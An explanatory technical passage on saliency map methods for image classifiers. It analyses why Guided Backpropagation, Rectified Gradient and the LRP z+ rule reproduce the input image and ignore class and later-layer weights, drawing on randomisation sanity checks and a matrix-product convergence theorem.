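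DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can assign different contributions to the same inputs. Suppose h = max(i₁ − 1, 0) and y = max(h + i₂ − 1, 0), with inputs (2, 1) and a reference of zero, so the output is 1. DeepLIFT gives both ReLUs a ratio of 1/2, so it assigns 1/2 to each input. Along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, the output unit is active only in the last third, when h is also active, so this method assigns 2/3 to the first input and 1/3 to the second. Ancona and colleagues found in 2017 that DeepLIFT was often a good approximation of Integrated Gradients in practice, and Sarpong and Commey list the two methods as converging for small changes of the input.

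Ancona and colleagues leave out DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation, on the grounds that these were designed for a particular activation function. A sum over paths also requires each path to contribute independently of the others, but a backward mask passes or blocks one path's signal depending on the signals that reach the unit along the other paths, and no function of z can express that dependence.

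They also leave out RevealCancel and the LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. The z+ rule would not fit the formula even with the weights changed, because its fraction is not a function of the weighted sum. Units 2 and 4 both have a weighted sum of 1, but their fractions are 1/2 and 1.

Other frameworks cover more methods. Deng and Zhang (2023) count five methods that fit modified gradient × input and 14 that fit their own framework, which uses interactions between inputs in a Taylor expansion. Such counts are a poor measure of how much a framework explains, since a more flexible formula fits more methods and rules out less.

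Sarpong and Commey instead sort methods by their assumptions, such as the choice of reference or the quantity that the backward pass conserves. This sorting separates rules that look similar in the common formula, such as the z+ rule, which conserves the logit, and Guided Backpropagation, which does not.

### The negative filtering rule

Zheng and colleagues look for common ground in what the rules do to the signal. They call a rule a negative filtering rule if it increases the inner product between the backward signal and the activations of the layer that the signal reaches. The inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For one layer, with the same signal arriving from above in both cases, the condition is

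$$\sum_i a_i\, \tilde{s}_i \;\geq\; \sum_i a_i\, s_i ,$$

where s̃ is the signal under the modified rule and s the signal under the ordinary one. At the lowest layer, the activations are the input itself. Equality covers cases where the rule finds nothing to remove.

Their propositions place Guided Backpropagation, Rectified Gradient and the z+ rule under this definition, which they use to explain why the maps resemble the input image. The proofs are in a supplement, so the small network can test only the propositions as stated. The table below compares the signals for class A. Its last column gives the cosine similarity with the input, which ignores the length of the signal.

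| Rule | Signal at the input | Inner product with (2, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2) | 4 | 0.50 |
| DeconvNet | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.45 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (3, −1) | 5 | 0.71 |
| Rectified Gradient, τ = 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| z+ rule | (1.6, 0.8) | 4 | 1.00 |
| z+ rule with 0/1 masks | (3, 1) | 7 | 0.99 |

### Guided Backpropagation and biases

The proposition for Guided Backpropagation holds in this case and in any network without biases. Without biases, an active unit's activation equals the sum of its weighted inputs, so the inner product below a layer is the sum of the scores a_j·s_j of the units that pass their signals. Activations are never negative, so blocking a negative signal removes a negative score and can only raise the sum.

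The gradient's inner product equals the logit at every layer. For Guided Backpropagation, the inner product starts at the logit and stays the same or grows at each layer toward the input. The sum of its map times the input is therefore always at least as large as the logit.

Biases can reverse this inequality. If unit 4 had incoming weights of (0, −1) and a bias of 2, its activation would still be 1 and logit A would still be 4. The gradient would become (3, 0), with an inner product of 6, while Guided Backpropagation would still give (3, −1) and 5. This is because the mask blocks a signal of −1 that would have passed through a weight of −1 and raised the second entry. The inequality holds again if the bias is counted as an extra input with the value 1, because the gradient's total then falls by 2 to 4.

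Without the forward mask, DeconvNet passes positive signals back through inactive units. These units have zero or negative weighted sums, so the signals can lower the inner product but never raise it. Unit 3 has a weighted sum of −1 and sends back a signal of 3, which subtracts 3 from the inner product. Blocking unit 4 adds only 1, so the inner product falls from 4 to 2.

### Rectified Gradient and the height of the threshold

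For Rectified Gradient, the inner product of 3 at τ = 2 contradicts the proposition. Whether this happens in a larger network depends on the threshold and on the balance of positive and negative scores. If the 15 positive scores in the earlier layer of 100 units run from 1 to 15, and the 15 negative scores from −0.5 to −7.5, the scores add up to 60, which is the inner product under the ordinary rule. At the 90th percentile, which Zheng and colleagues use, ten units pass their signals and their scores add up to 105. At the 95th percentile the total is 65, still above the 60 that the inequality requires. At the 98th percentile, which Kim and colleagues chose for ImageNet, only the scores of 14 and 15 remain, and their total of 29 is less than half the required value.

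The proposition can therefore hold in the setting Zheng and colleagues tested but fail in the setting where the method's inventors recommend using it.

### The z+ rule and its fractions

The normalisation in the z+ rule can change the direction of the map, although Zheng and colleagues treat it as irrelevant. The fraction at logit A multiplies the whole signal by one number, which leaves the direction unchanged. But units 1 and 2 have different fractions, so the normalisation changes their relative weight. Without it, the map is (6, 1) instead of (3.2, 0.8), and the first input gets six times the credit of the second instead of four times.

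The normalisation also determines whether the inequality is strict. The inner product rises from 4 to 7 with 0/1 masks, but stays at 4 with the fractions because the normalised rule conserves relevance. In a network without biases, the real z+ rule therefore meets the condition only with equality.

Dropping the normalisation also makes the result depend on the sign of the arriving signal. Removing negative weights raises the inner product when the signal is positive and lowers it when the signal is negative. The pure z+ rule never sends a negative signal, but LRP users often apply the basic rule in the upper layers, which does. For class B, the basic rule sends (2, −1, 0, 1) to the hidden units. Using positive weights with 0/1 masks then gives (1, 3) at the input and an inner product of 5, compared with (1, 4) and 6 for the gradient. Restoring the fractions gives (1.5, 3) and brings the inner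 product back to 6.

### Inner product and direction

The failures affect the look of the maps less than you would expect from the inequality. At τ = 2, Rectified Gradient has a smaller inner product with the input than the gradient does, but a much higher cosine similarity, 0.95 against 0.50. The inner product is smaller because it depends on length as well as direction, and Rectified Gradient's signal is shorter. The z+ rule leaves the inner product unchanged, but its signal points in exactly the direction of the input. High similarities are easy to get with only two inputs, so these values do not predict what happens with thousands of pixels.

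A larger inner product also doesn't guarantee a closer resemblance. Doubling the gradient to (6, −4) would raise the inner product from 4 to 8 and satisfy the inequality, but the map would look the same. An explanation of why the maps resemble the input therefore also has to show why the parts of the signal that point away from the input shrink or cancel as they pass backward through the layers.

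## Why the maps resemble the input image

Guided Backpropagation maps often look like line drawings of the input photograph. In 2018, Nie and colleagues traced this resemblance to the backward rule itself, using a theorem about networks with random weights. They showed that even when the network is untrained, the map is approximately the input image, regardless of which logit the map is computed for. They call this effect image recovery.

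### The theorem and its premises

The theorem concerns a network with one convolutional hidden layer, ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. Each hidden unit applies a filter, one of the layer's small sets of shared weights, to one patch of the image. The theorem assumes that

- every weight in both layers is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance c²,
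- the number of filters, N, is large,
- the units have no biases.

An example with a two-pixel patch, (2, 1), shows why the image comes back. The filter (3, −1) responds to this patch with a weighted sum of 5. Reflecting the filter across the patch's direction gives (1, 3), which also responds with 5. The two filters have the same length, so they are equally likely under the Gaussian distribution. They add up to (4, 2), twice the patch, because their components perpendicular to the patch, (1, −2) and (−1, 2), cancel.

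This works only if both filters receive signals of the same sign. With signals of 1 and −1, the ordinary rule would subtract one filter from the other and give (2, −4), which is perpendicular to the patch. Random weights to the logit are negative as often as positive, so without a backward mask the filters' contributions in the direction of the patch cancel on average. The mask removes the negative signals, so every remaining filter contributes in the direction of the patch.

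For a general patch u, let w_i be the filters and s_i the signals arriving at their units. Guided Backpropagation sends back

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(s_i,0)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i^{T}u>0]\;w_i .$$

With many filters, this sum is close to N times the average of one term. The signals here are the weights of the upper layer, which are independent of the filters, so the average splits into a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(s,0)]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w^{T}u>0]\,w\big]
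=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

The choice of class affects the map only through the signals, and their average after masking is the same positive number for every logit. Reassembling the patches therefore gives the same picture for every class.

### What happens to the length of a patch

The average contains the patch divided by its length, so it preserves only the patch's direction. For example, the patches (2, 1) and (20, 10) appear equally strong in the result. Nie and colleagues therefore assume in the corrected version of their proof that all patches have the same length. They thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the earlier version.

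Photographs do not meet this condition, since a patch of bright sky has a much larger norm than a patch of shadow. When the condition fails, each pixel of the map is the image's pixel multiplied by a local gain, the sum of 1/‖u‖ over all patches u that cover the pixel. The gain is high where pixel values are close to zero and low elsewhere, so the map is a copy of the image with the differences in strength between regions evened out. A viewer would still recognise the picture, but the theorem's claim that the map approximates the image is too strong.

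### Why the gradient and DeconvNet give noise

In the same random network, the gradient and DeconvNet maps are approximately Gaussian noise, because each rule lacks one of the two masks that the proof needs. The gradient applies the forward mask, but its signals have both signs and average to zero. DeconvNet keeps only positive signals, but it includes filters whether or not they responded to the patch. The filters (3, −1) and (−3, 1) are equally likely, so without the forward mask they cancel.

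The gradient's noise is accurate here, because the logit of a random network really does depend on the pixels in this haphazard way.

Nie and colleagues also find a small term in the gradient's covariance that contains information about the image, which they neglect because the noise is much larger. The term seems to be an artefact of their calculation, which models an inactive filter as a random vector perpendicular to the patch, whereas the forward mask replaces it with zero. Using zeros removes the term and leaves the averages in the theorem unchanged.

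With max-pooling, DeconvNet also recovers the image, because the switches replace the missing forward mask. Adding more filters brings Guided Backpropagation arbitrarily close to the average, but does not correct DeconvNet's mismatches between switches and masks.

### Why small filters matter

The average describes the map only if the network has enough filters for the random parts to cancel. Nie and colleagues give a bound on the number of filters needed for an error of ε. The bound grows in proportion to p/ε², where p is the number of values in a patch. For filters of size 3×3×3, p is 27, and they estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1.

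The same premises give a rough formula for the cosine similarity between a patch and what comes back. Each term of the sum contributes c²/2π along the patch on average. In each of the p − 1 perpendicular directions it contributes random values with variance c⁴/4. Adding up N terms gives

$$\text{cosine}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi^2 (p-1)/N}} .$$

For 1,000 filters of size 3×3×3, the similarity is about 0.89. In a fully connected network, the "patch" is the whole image, so with 224×224 pixels in three colours and 4,096 hidden units, the similarity is about 0.05 and the map would look like noise. Overlapping patches further increase the similarity in a convolutional network, because each pixel receives several estimates whose errors partly cancel.

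### Experiments with random networks

Nie and colleagues tested these predictions in 2018 on a photograph of a tabby cat. Their random convolutional network had 256 filters of size 7×7×3, and their fully connected network had 4,096 hidden units. They applied three backward rules to each network, and only Guided Backpropagation in the convolutional network gave a recognisable cat. After they added max-pooling to this network, DeconvNet's map became recognisable too, while the other two maps hardly changed.

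They then varied the size of the hidden layer. In the convolutional network, the picture improved as the number of filters increased from 8 to 64. For the fully connected network, they shrank the image to 64×64 pixels to save computation, which also makes recovery easier because p is smaller. Even with 70,000 hidden units, the result was not as good as the convolutional network's with 64 filters. The comparison slightly overstates the convolutional network's advantage, since each filter produces a unit at every position, so 64 filters amount to far more than 64 units. It still supports the point about patch size, because the formula depends on how many filters respond to a patch relative to the number of values in it.

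In a much deeper network, VGG-16 with random weights, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet again reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient gave noise. Random ResNet-50 networks behaved much the same, except for a grid-like texture. Nie and colleagues tentatively attribute this texture to skip connections, which carry activations past some of the layers.

### The step to deep networks

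The theorem covers one hidden layer. To extend it to deep random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signals arriving at the first hidden layer are approximately independent Gaussian values with mean zero, as in the one-layer case, so depth should make little difference.

The argument leaves out the effect of any single weight on whether the unit above it is active. Each such effect is tiny in a wide layer, but image recovery is the sum of many of these effects. A filter is slightly more likely to be active if its weight on a bright pixel is positive, so the sum of the active filters is larger at bright pixels. Likewise, in the higher layers, the active units' weights add up to something that resembles the activations below.

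The formula for the cosine similarity also applies between two hidden layers. If both have the same large number of units and the weights between them are random, the signal sent down has a similarity of about 0.3 with the lower layer's activations, so it does not have mean zero at every unit. The conclusion about deep networks still holds, because such a signal gives more weight to the filters that respond most strongly to the image, and those filters reproduce the image best.

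### The argument for trained weights

Training destroys the symmetry that the theorem relies on. Nie and colleagues therefore use a looser argument for trained networks, in two steps.

The trained filters in a convolutional layer occupy only a small part of the space of possible filters, so some patches activate none of them. Suppose every filter in a layer has two weights, both positive. A patch of (−2, −1) then gives every unit a negative sum, and the forward mask removes the patch from the map. Other patches get through, so the map recovers only part of the image, and the trained filters determine which part.

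The rest of the argument, about the fully connected layers, is weaker. The map for a logit is a weighted sum of the maps for the individual units in the first fully connected layer, and the backward mask makes these weights non-negative. Nie and colleagues treat the units' maps as approximately the same picture. The weighted average of the maps is then close to that picture whatever the weights, so it is approximately the same for every class.

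For this step they show histograms of the weights into two randomly chosen units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The experiments are better evidence that the units' maps are alike. Histograms cannot establish this, because they show how often each weight value occurs but not which feature it multiplies. Two units can have identical histograms while responding to opposite corners of the image.

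### Trained and partly trained networks

In a trained VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation keeps the object's outlines but no longer reproduces much of the background. Nie and colleagues compared these maps with a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The two look similar, but the edge detector also marks background edges that Guided Backpropagation leaves out.

Part of this look is unavoidable because, before the input step, every rule that uses the first layer's weights unchanged builds its map from that layer's filters. In trained image classifiers, many of those filters detect edges. The upper layers can change only how much of each filter appears at each position.

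To find out which layers remove the background, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more background disappeared. Once the trained weights reached the fifth and last group of convolutional layers, the map was almost the same as in the fully trained network, even though the fully connected layers were still random.

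They also did the reverse, making one layer random in an otherwise trained network:

| Random layer | Guided Backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | blurry |
| First layer of the third convolutional group | clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth convolutional group | clean, without the background |

The early layers thus affect the map most. These comparisons were made by eye on a few images, but they fit the idea that convolutional layers filter the image and the rest of the network adds little to the map.

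Nie and colleagues also tested the image-recovery explanation with an adversarial example, a photograph of a panda altered imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed, as expected if those two methods recover the input image. They then measured the distance between the maps of two randomly chosen logits on 10,000 ImageNet test images. This distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods, in both the random and the trained network.

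### From Gaussian to isotropic weights

Zheng and colleagues extended the theory in 2025. In their version, the weights do not have to be Gaussian but only isotropic, which means that a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. The mirror-image argument shows why this is enough. It needs each filter and its reflection to be equally likely, and says nothing about how the filters' lengths are distributed. For any isotropic distribution with a finite average length,

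$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w^{T}u>0]\,w\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|w^{T}\hat u|\,\big]\;\hat u, \qquad \hat u=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

Filters spread evenly around a ring satisfy the condition exactly, although none of their individual weights is Gaussian. Weights drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1 do not satisfy it, because two such weights fill a square, which has corners. The effect is small. For the patch (2, 1), averaging over the active half of the square gives about (0.229, 0.083). The first pixel is then 2.75 times as strong as the second instead of twice as strong, but the cosine similarity with the patch is still 0.99. The difference shrinks with larger patches, provided that no single pixel dominates, because the weighted sum of many independent weights is nearly Gaussian.

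Isotropy is still a strong requirement for a trained network. If every filter in a layer were a multiple of (1, −1), the map of each patch would be a multiple of (1, −1), whatever the patch looked like. When the filters cover only some directions, alignment can recover only the part of the image that lies in those directions.

### Alignment from layer to layer

The other part of the extension is a cascade across layers, which the 2018 argument for deep networks lacked. According to Zheng and colleagues, aligning the backward signal with one layer's activations helps to align it with those of the layer below.

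A calculation for one random Gaussian layer shows how much it can help. Suppose the layer has 256 filters of size 3×3×3. If the signals are positive but unrelated to the activations, as they are just below a random logit, the earlier formula gives a similarity of 0.71 with the patch. Now suppose instead that each unit's signal is proportional to its activation. Filters that match the patch well then count for more, and the formula becomes

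$$\text{cosine}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2(p-1)/N}},$$

which gives 0.91. To reach the same similarity, the layer needs only about a fifth as many filters as with unrelated signals. Real signals fall between these two cases, since a lower layer receives a signal that is only partly aligned.

The ordinary gradient doesn't start this process in a random network. Its signals below the logit have both signs and mean zero, so on average they aren't aligned with the activations, and the next layer has no alignment to strengthen.

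### Rectified Gradient and the z+ rule

The mirror-image argument also applies to Rectified Gradient in the random network with one hidden layer. Kim and colleagues claim that the method avoids image recovery because its scores are non-Gaussian and its threshold varies, but neither property matters in this network. For any given signal, a unit's score depends on the filter only through its weighted sum for the patch. A filter and its reflection have the same weighted sum, so either both pass the threshold or neither does. The signal that reaches the input therefore still points along the patch on average.

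The threshold changes the strength of each patch. Patches with large values produce larger activations and pass more signals, so they appear more strongly in the map instead of being evened out. At a very high threshold, few filters remain, so the random parts cancel less completely. Kim and colleagues saw the maps on the plateau below the 80th percentile as reconstructions of the input.

The z+ rule can produce a similar picture without the filters recovering the image patch by patch, because it multiplies the backward signal by the input at the input layer. In a wide, fully connected random network, the positive weights from each pixel to the next layer have roughly the same sum. The backward signal is therefore nearly uniform across pixels, and multiplying it by the input produces the image.

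Input alignment can be a misleading measure because a flat map can have a high cosine similarity with an image whose pixel values are all positive. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a flat map scores about 0.87 despite showing nothing about the image. Subtracting the mean from both the map and the image first would remove this effect.

### Does the map show what the network uses?

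According to Zheng and colleagues, the maps reflect the information in the input that the model uses to make its decision, and readers should not treat them as scores for individual pixels. This would explain why a map can be clear and informative without ranking the pixels correctly.

The idea has some support. Maps from trained networks omit background that maps from random networks keep, so the maps reveal something about what training has done. The detail in maps from random networks is also consistent with the idea, because a random network's logit depends on nearly every detail of the image.

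The partly trained networks are harder to reconcile with it. When Nie and colleagues left the fully connected layers of VGG-16 random, those layers combined the features arbitrarily, and the resulting decisions had nothing to do with the trained network's, yet the maps stayed almost the same. The maps show information that the convolutional layers pass on, whether or not it affects the decision.

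The backward mask in Guided Backpropagation can make a map more like the image by adding an input that the network ignores. Suppose a network has three hidden units, h₁ = max(x₁, 0), h₂ = max(x₂, 0) and h₃ = max(x₂, 0), and the logit h₁ + h₂ − h₃. The last two units always cancel, so x₂ never affects the logit. At the input (2, 1), the gradient is (1, 0). Guided Backpropagation deletes the signal of −1 at h₃ but keeps the signal of 1 at h₂, which gives (1, 1). This map has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the input, compared with 0.89 for the gradient.

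Sarpong and Commey regard failures of attribution methods, including those of Guided Backpropagation, as cases where someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for. That is fair to the origins of Guided Backpropagation, since Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see which pattern in an image activates a hidden unit, and a partial copy of the image is a reasonable answer to that. In the example, the second input activates h₂ but plays no part in the logit, so the map would mislead a user who wants to know why the network chose a class.

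## Why many maps ignore the class and the later layers

A map that explains why a network chose a class should change if the user asks about another class or if someone replaces the weights that led to the choice. Class sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the backward pass starts from a different logit. The parameter randomisation test checks whether the map changes when random weights replace the trained ones.

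The two checks overlap at the last layer. If class A in the small network had the same weights as class B, the two classes would have the same map. So a method whose map doesn't depend on the last layer's weights must also give every class the same map.

The table compares the two classes' maps in the small network, each multiplied by the input (2, 1). The z+ rule already includes this multiplication.

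| Rule | Class A | Class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (6, −2) | (2, 4) | 0.14 |
| DeconvNet | (0, 2) | (4, 3) | 0.60 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (6, −1) | (4, 3) | 0.69 |
| z+ rule | (3.2, 0.8) | (3.43, 2.57) | 0.92 |
| Rectified Gradient, τ = 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 1.00 |

The two gradient maps are almost at right angles, while the two z+ maps point in nearly the same direction. The z+ maps' cosine similarity is high partly because they have no negative entries. Even two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 if their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but researchers have measured similarities much closer to 1 in large classifiers.

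### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map cannot help anyone debug a network if it does not depend on what the network has learned. They tested for this dependence by randomising the network's weights. In the cascading version of the test, they randomised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained. They ran both versions on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 blocks, and on smaller networks for images of digits and clothing.

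They compared the maps before and after by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values. For the ImageNet maps they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges. As a control, they compared 50 gradient maps with random noise, and all the measures averaged close to zero.

In these 2018 tests, the gradient map changed when the weights changed, but the Guided Backpropagation map did not change no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data.

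Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomised. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but when signs were kept it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Multiplying by the input explains the difference, because a pixel with a large value tends to get a large score, whether positive or negative. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors, which left the structure of the image visible. A reader who judges such maps by their outlines can therefore miss that the network has been randomised.

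"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Guided Backpropagation's map of a digit for such a network differed from its map for a network trained on the correct labels, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### Correcting the 2018 result

When Sixt and colleagues repeated the parameter randomisation test in 2020, their Guided Backpropagation maps differed from the published ones. They traced the difference to a bug in the 2018 implementation, which had kept the maps identical even after the early layers were randomised. The finding that these maps do not depend on the parameters at all was therefore wrong. It was also implausible, because Guided Backpropagation builds its map from the first layer's filters, so randomising those filters changes the map.

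A narrower finding still held after the correction, and it turned out to apply to many more methods. As the layers of VGG-16 were randomised from the last one down, the maps from Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, Rectified Gradient, PatternAttribution and the methods based on the z+ rule stayed almost the same through the later layers. Their SSIM was still close to 1 after the randomisation had reached some of the convolutional layers. DeepLIFT was the only modified rule in the study whose maps changed clearly.

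Randomising the last layer sometimes made the explained logit negative. The z+ rule passes the logit's sign on to every pixel, so the whole map turned negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity. Otherwise, a change of sign alone would have looked like sensitivity to the weights.

A test of class sensitivity on the unchanged network compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a randomly chosen one. The same group of methods gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

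Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because most images in the standard datasets contain one object, so a map that highlights the object looks right for the predicted class. There is also no correct map to compare it with. They accept that the problem may not matter in every application. Someone looking for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, for example, may only need local features, and these scans rarely contain evidence for a competing class.

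### Why positive weights erase the starting signal

For the z+ rule, Sixt and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about products of matrices. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with one column for each upper unit. The column contains the shares of that unit's relevance that go to the units below. In the small network, the columns for the three active hidden units are (2/3, 1/3), (1, 0) and (0, 1). These matrices never have negative entries, so their product over all layers has none either.

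The theorem states that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which all columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix can be written as a column c times a row γᵀ. For any starting signal v,

$$C v = c\,(\gamma^{T} v).$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the map's pattern is always c, and the starting signal can change only the map's strength and sign.

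A matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose one class starts with the signal (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). The two maps are then the two columns of the product:

| Layers | Map for one class | Map for the other | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The reason is that each new column is a mixture of the old ones. If all the weights in the mixture are non-negative, the result lies somewhere between the old columns, so the widest angle between columns cannot grow. To see this, let v_i be the columns of the product so far, scaled to length 1, and let s be the smallest cosine between any two of them. The next matrix mixes them with non-negative weights a_i to form one new column and b_j to form another. The cosine between the new columns is

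$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, v_i^{T} v_j}{\lVert \sum_i a_i v_i \rVert\;\lVert \sum_j b_j v_j \rVert}\;\ge\; \frac{s\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j}{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)\big(\sum_j b_j\big)} = s .$$

Every dot product of two columns in the numerator is at least s, and the length of a sum in the denominator is at most the sum of the lengths. The smallest cosine therefore never falls, and since it cannot exceed 1, it must approach a limit. If that limit were below 1, the cosine would keep growing by at least a fixed factor and eventually exceed 1, which is impossible, so the limit is 1. The argument fails only for a few special kinds of matrix, which the theorem's premises exclude.

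### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee of convergence depends on the matrices having no negative entries, because a negative entry can push a new column outside the range of the old ones. For example, multiplying the matrix above by one with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) gives columns of (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are at right angles. Negative entries don't always prevent convergence, though. If every layer used the matrix with negative entries, two layers would give columns of (5, −4) and (−4, 5), which point in nearly opposite directions and so show the same pattern with the sign reversed.

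The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices of bounded size whose entries converge. A real network has finitely many layers, which need not resemble one another, so we cannot use the theorem alone to determine how close the product of 16 layers' matrices is to rank one.

**No column may be all zeros.** A column of zeros belongs to a unit that passes nothing on, and it has no direction to compare with the others.

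**No two columns may be at right angles in the limit.** Two columns without negative entries are at right angles only if no lower unit has a nonzero entry in both. If every unit passed all its relevance to a separate lower unit, different starting signals would never mix. The small network's columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are an example within a single layer. The network's high similarity between classes A and B comes from unit 1, which supplies most of the positive evidence for both, not from a long product of matrices.

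The last premise matters for convolutional layers. A 1×1 convolution combines channels only within each position, so the signals converge separately at each position. Overlapping 3×3 filters connect neighbouring positions, so the convergence spreads across the image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers. In the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50, however, the feature maps have only 7×7 positions, so a few 3×3 convolutions in a row connect nearly all of them.

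Sixt and colleagues estimated the speed of convergence by simulating chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating every filter as 1×1. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even when half the entries in each matrix were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns were the same up to rounding error.

### Measuring the convergence in trained networks

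Sixt and colleagues then measured the effect using cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the backward signal at a late layer with random Gaussian values, propagated it downward under the method's own rule, and repeated this with different random values. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting signals. A value near 1 means that the signal's direction barely depends on the random values it started from.

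The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, with 200 validation images and five random signals per image. Only basic LRP and DeepLIFT did not converge. According to the paper, the signals of all other methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The z+ rule and PatternNet converged fastest. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z+ rule differed from 1 by less than a millionth.

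Tests with random signals, if anything, understate how strongly the z+ rule makes relevance converge. Random signals contain both positive and negative values, whereas the relevance of a positive logit is never negative under this rule. Signals with mixed signs may not converge. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) leaves (1, −1) unchanged however often it is applied.

In convolutional layers, the measure compares the signals separately at each position. A value of 1 therefore means that the proportions between channels no longer depend on the starting signal, but the signal's strength at different positions may still depend on it. A map could then keep the same fine detail for every class but brighten different regions.

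Several methods converged even though the theorem does not cover them. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has negative entries, but they are apparently too few or too weak to prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4, the rule converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.

PatternNet's patterns can be negative too. The covariance matrix used to compute them pulls every pattern towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In almost all layers of VGG-16, the patterns' strongest shared direction was more than six times as strong as the next. Sixt and colleagues could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution, and they supported their explanation with measurements on a single set of patterns.

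### Why the theorem does not cover backward masks

Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and Rectified Gradient keep the negative weights, so their matrices do not meet the theorem's main premise. Because their masks also depend on the signal, there is no fixed product of matrices that could approach rank one.

A backward mask can even prevent convergence. Suppose every layer has the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and all units are active. The matrix turns the signal (1, 0) into (2, −1), and the mask then sets the negative entry to zero, leaving (2, 0). After each mask, this signal is still confined to the first unit, and a signal that starts as (0, 1) is still confined to the second, so the two remain at right angles through any number of layers. Under the ordinary rule, they would soon show the same pattern, apart from sign.

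Sixt and colleagues accept that these methods fail for a different reason, and they cite Nie and colleagues' image-recovery theorem.

Sixt and colleagues tested Rectified Gradient with the 98th-percentile threshold that Kim and colleagues recommend, so an unsuitable threshold does not explain the failure. Khakzar and colleagues also found that the method produces nearly identical maps for different classes. Both results contradict the claim by Kim and colleagues that the method is at least as class-sensitive as others.

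### Does the randomisation test misjudge methods?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that methods that fail the randomisation test can do well on other tests. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's score fell. In this test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below all three.

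Part of their explanation concerns the measure of similarity. For two maps a and b, one factor in the SSIM of a patch is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{ab} + C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2},$$

where σ_ab is the covariance between the two patches, σ_a² and σ_b² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore pass with nearly the best possible result. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good scores may owe something to this effect.

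This is a strong argument against ranking methods by their scores, but it does not justify a method whose maps hardly change. Binder and colleagues agree that a faithful explanation should change when the parameters change, and they recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes.

They also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make the logit respond to it, so the patch should stay dark in the map. Skip connections preserve even more of this behaviour. When they randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their earlier values, because much of the signal had bypassed that layer. A faithful map should therefore stay similar too.

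Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose the activations in one group are at least K times as large as those in another, and a unit combines them with random Gaussian weights of mean zero. If the large group's contribution is positive, the chance that the small group contributes more is at most

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}\right),$$

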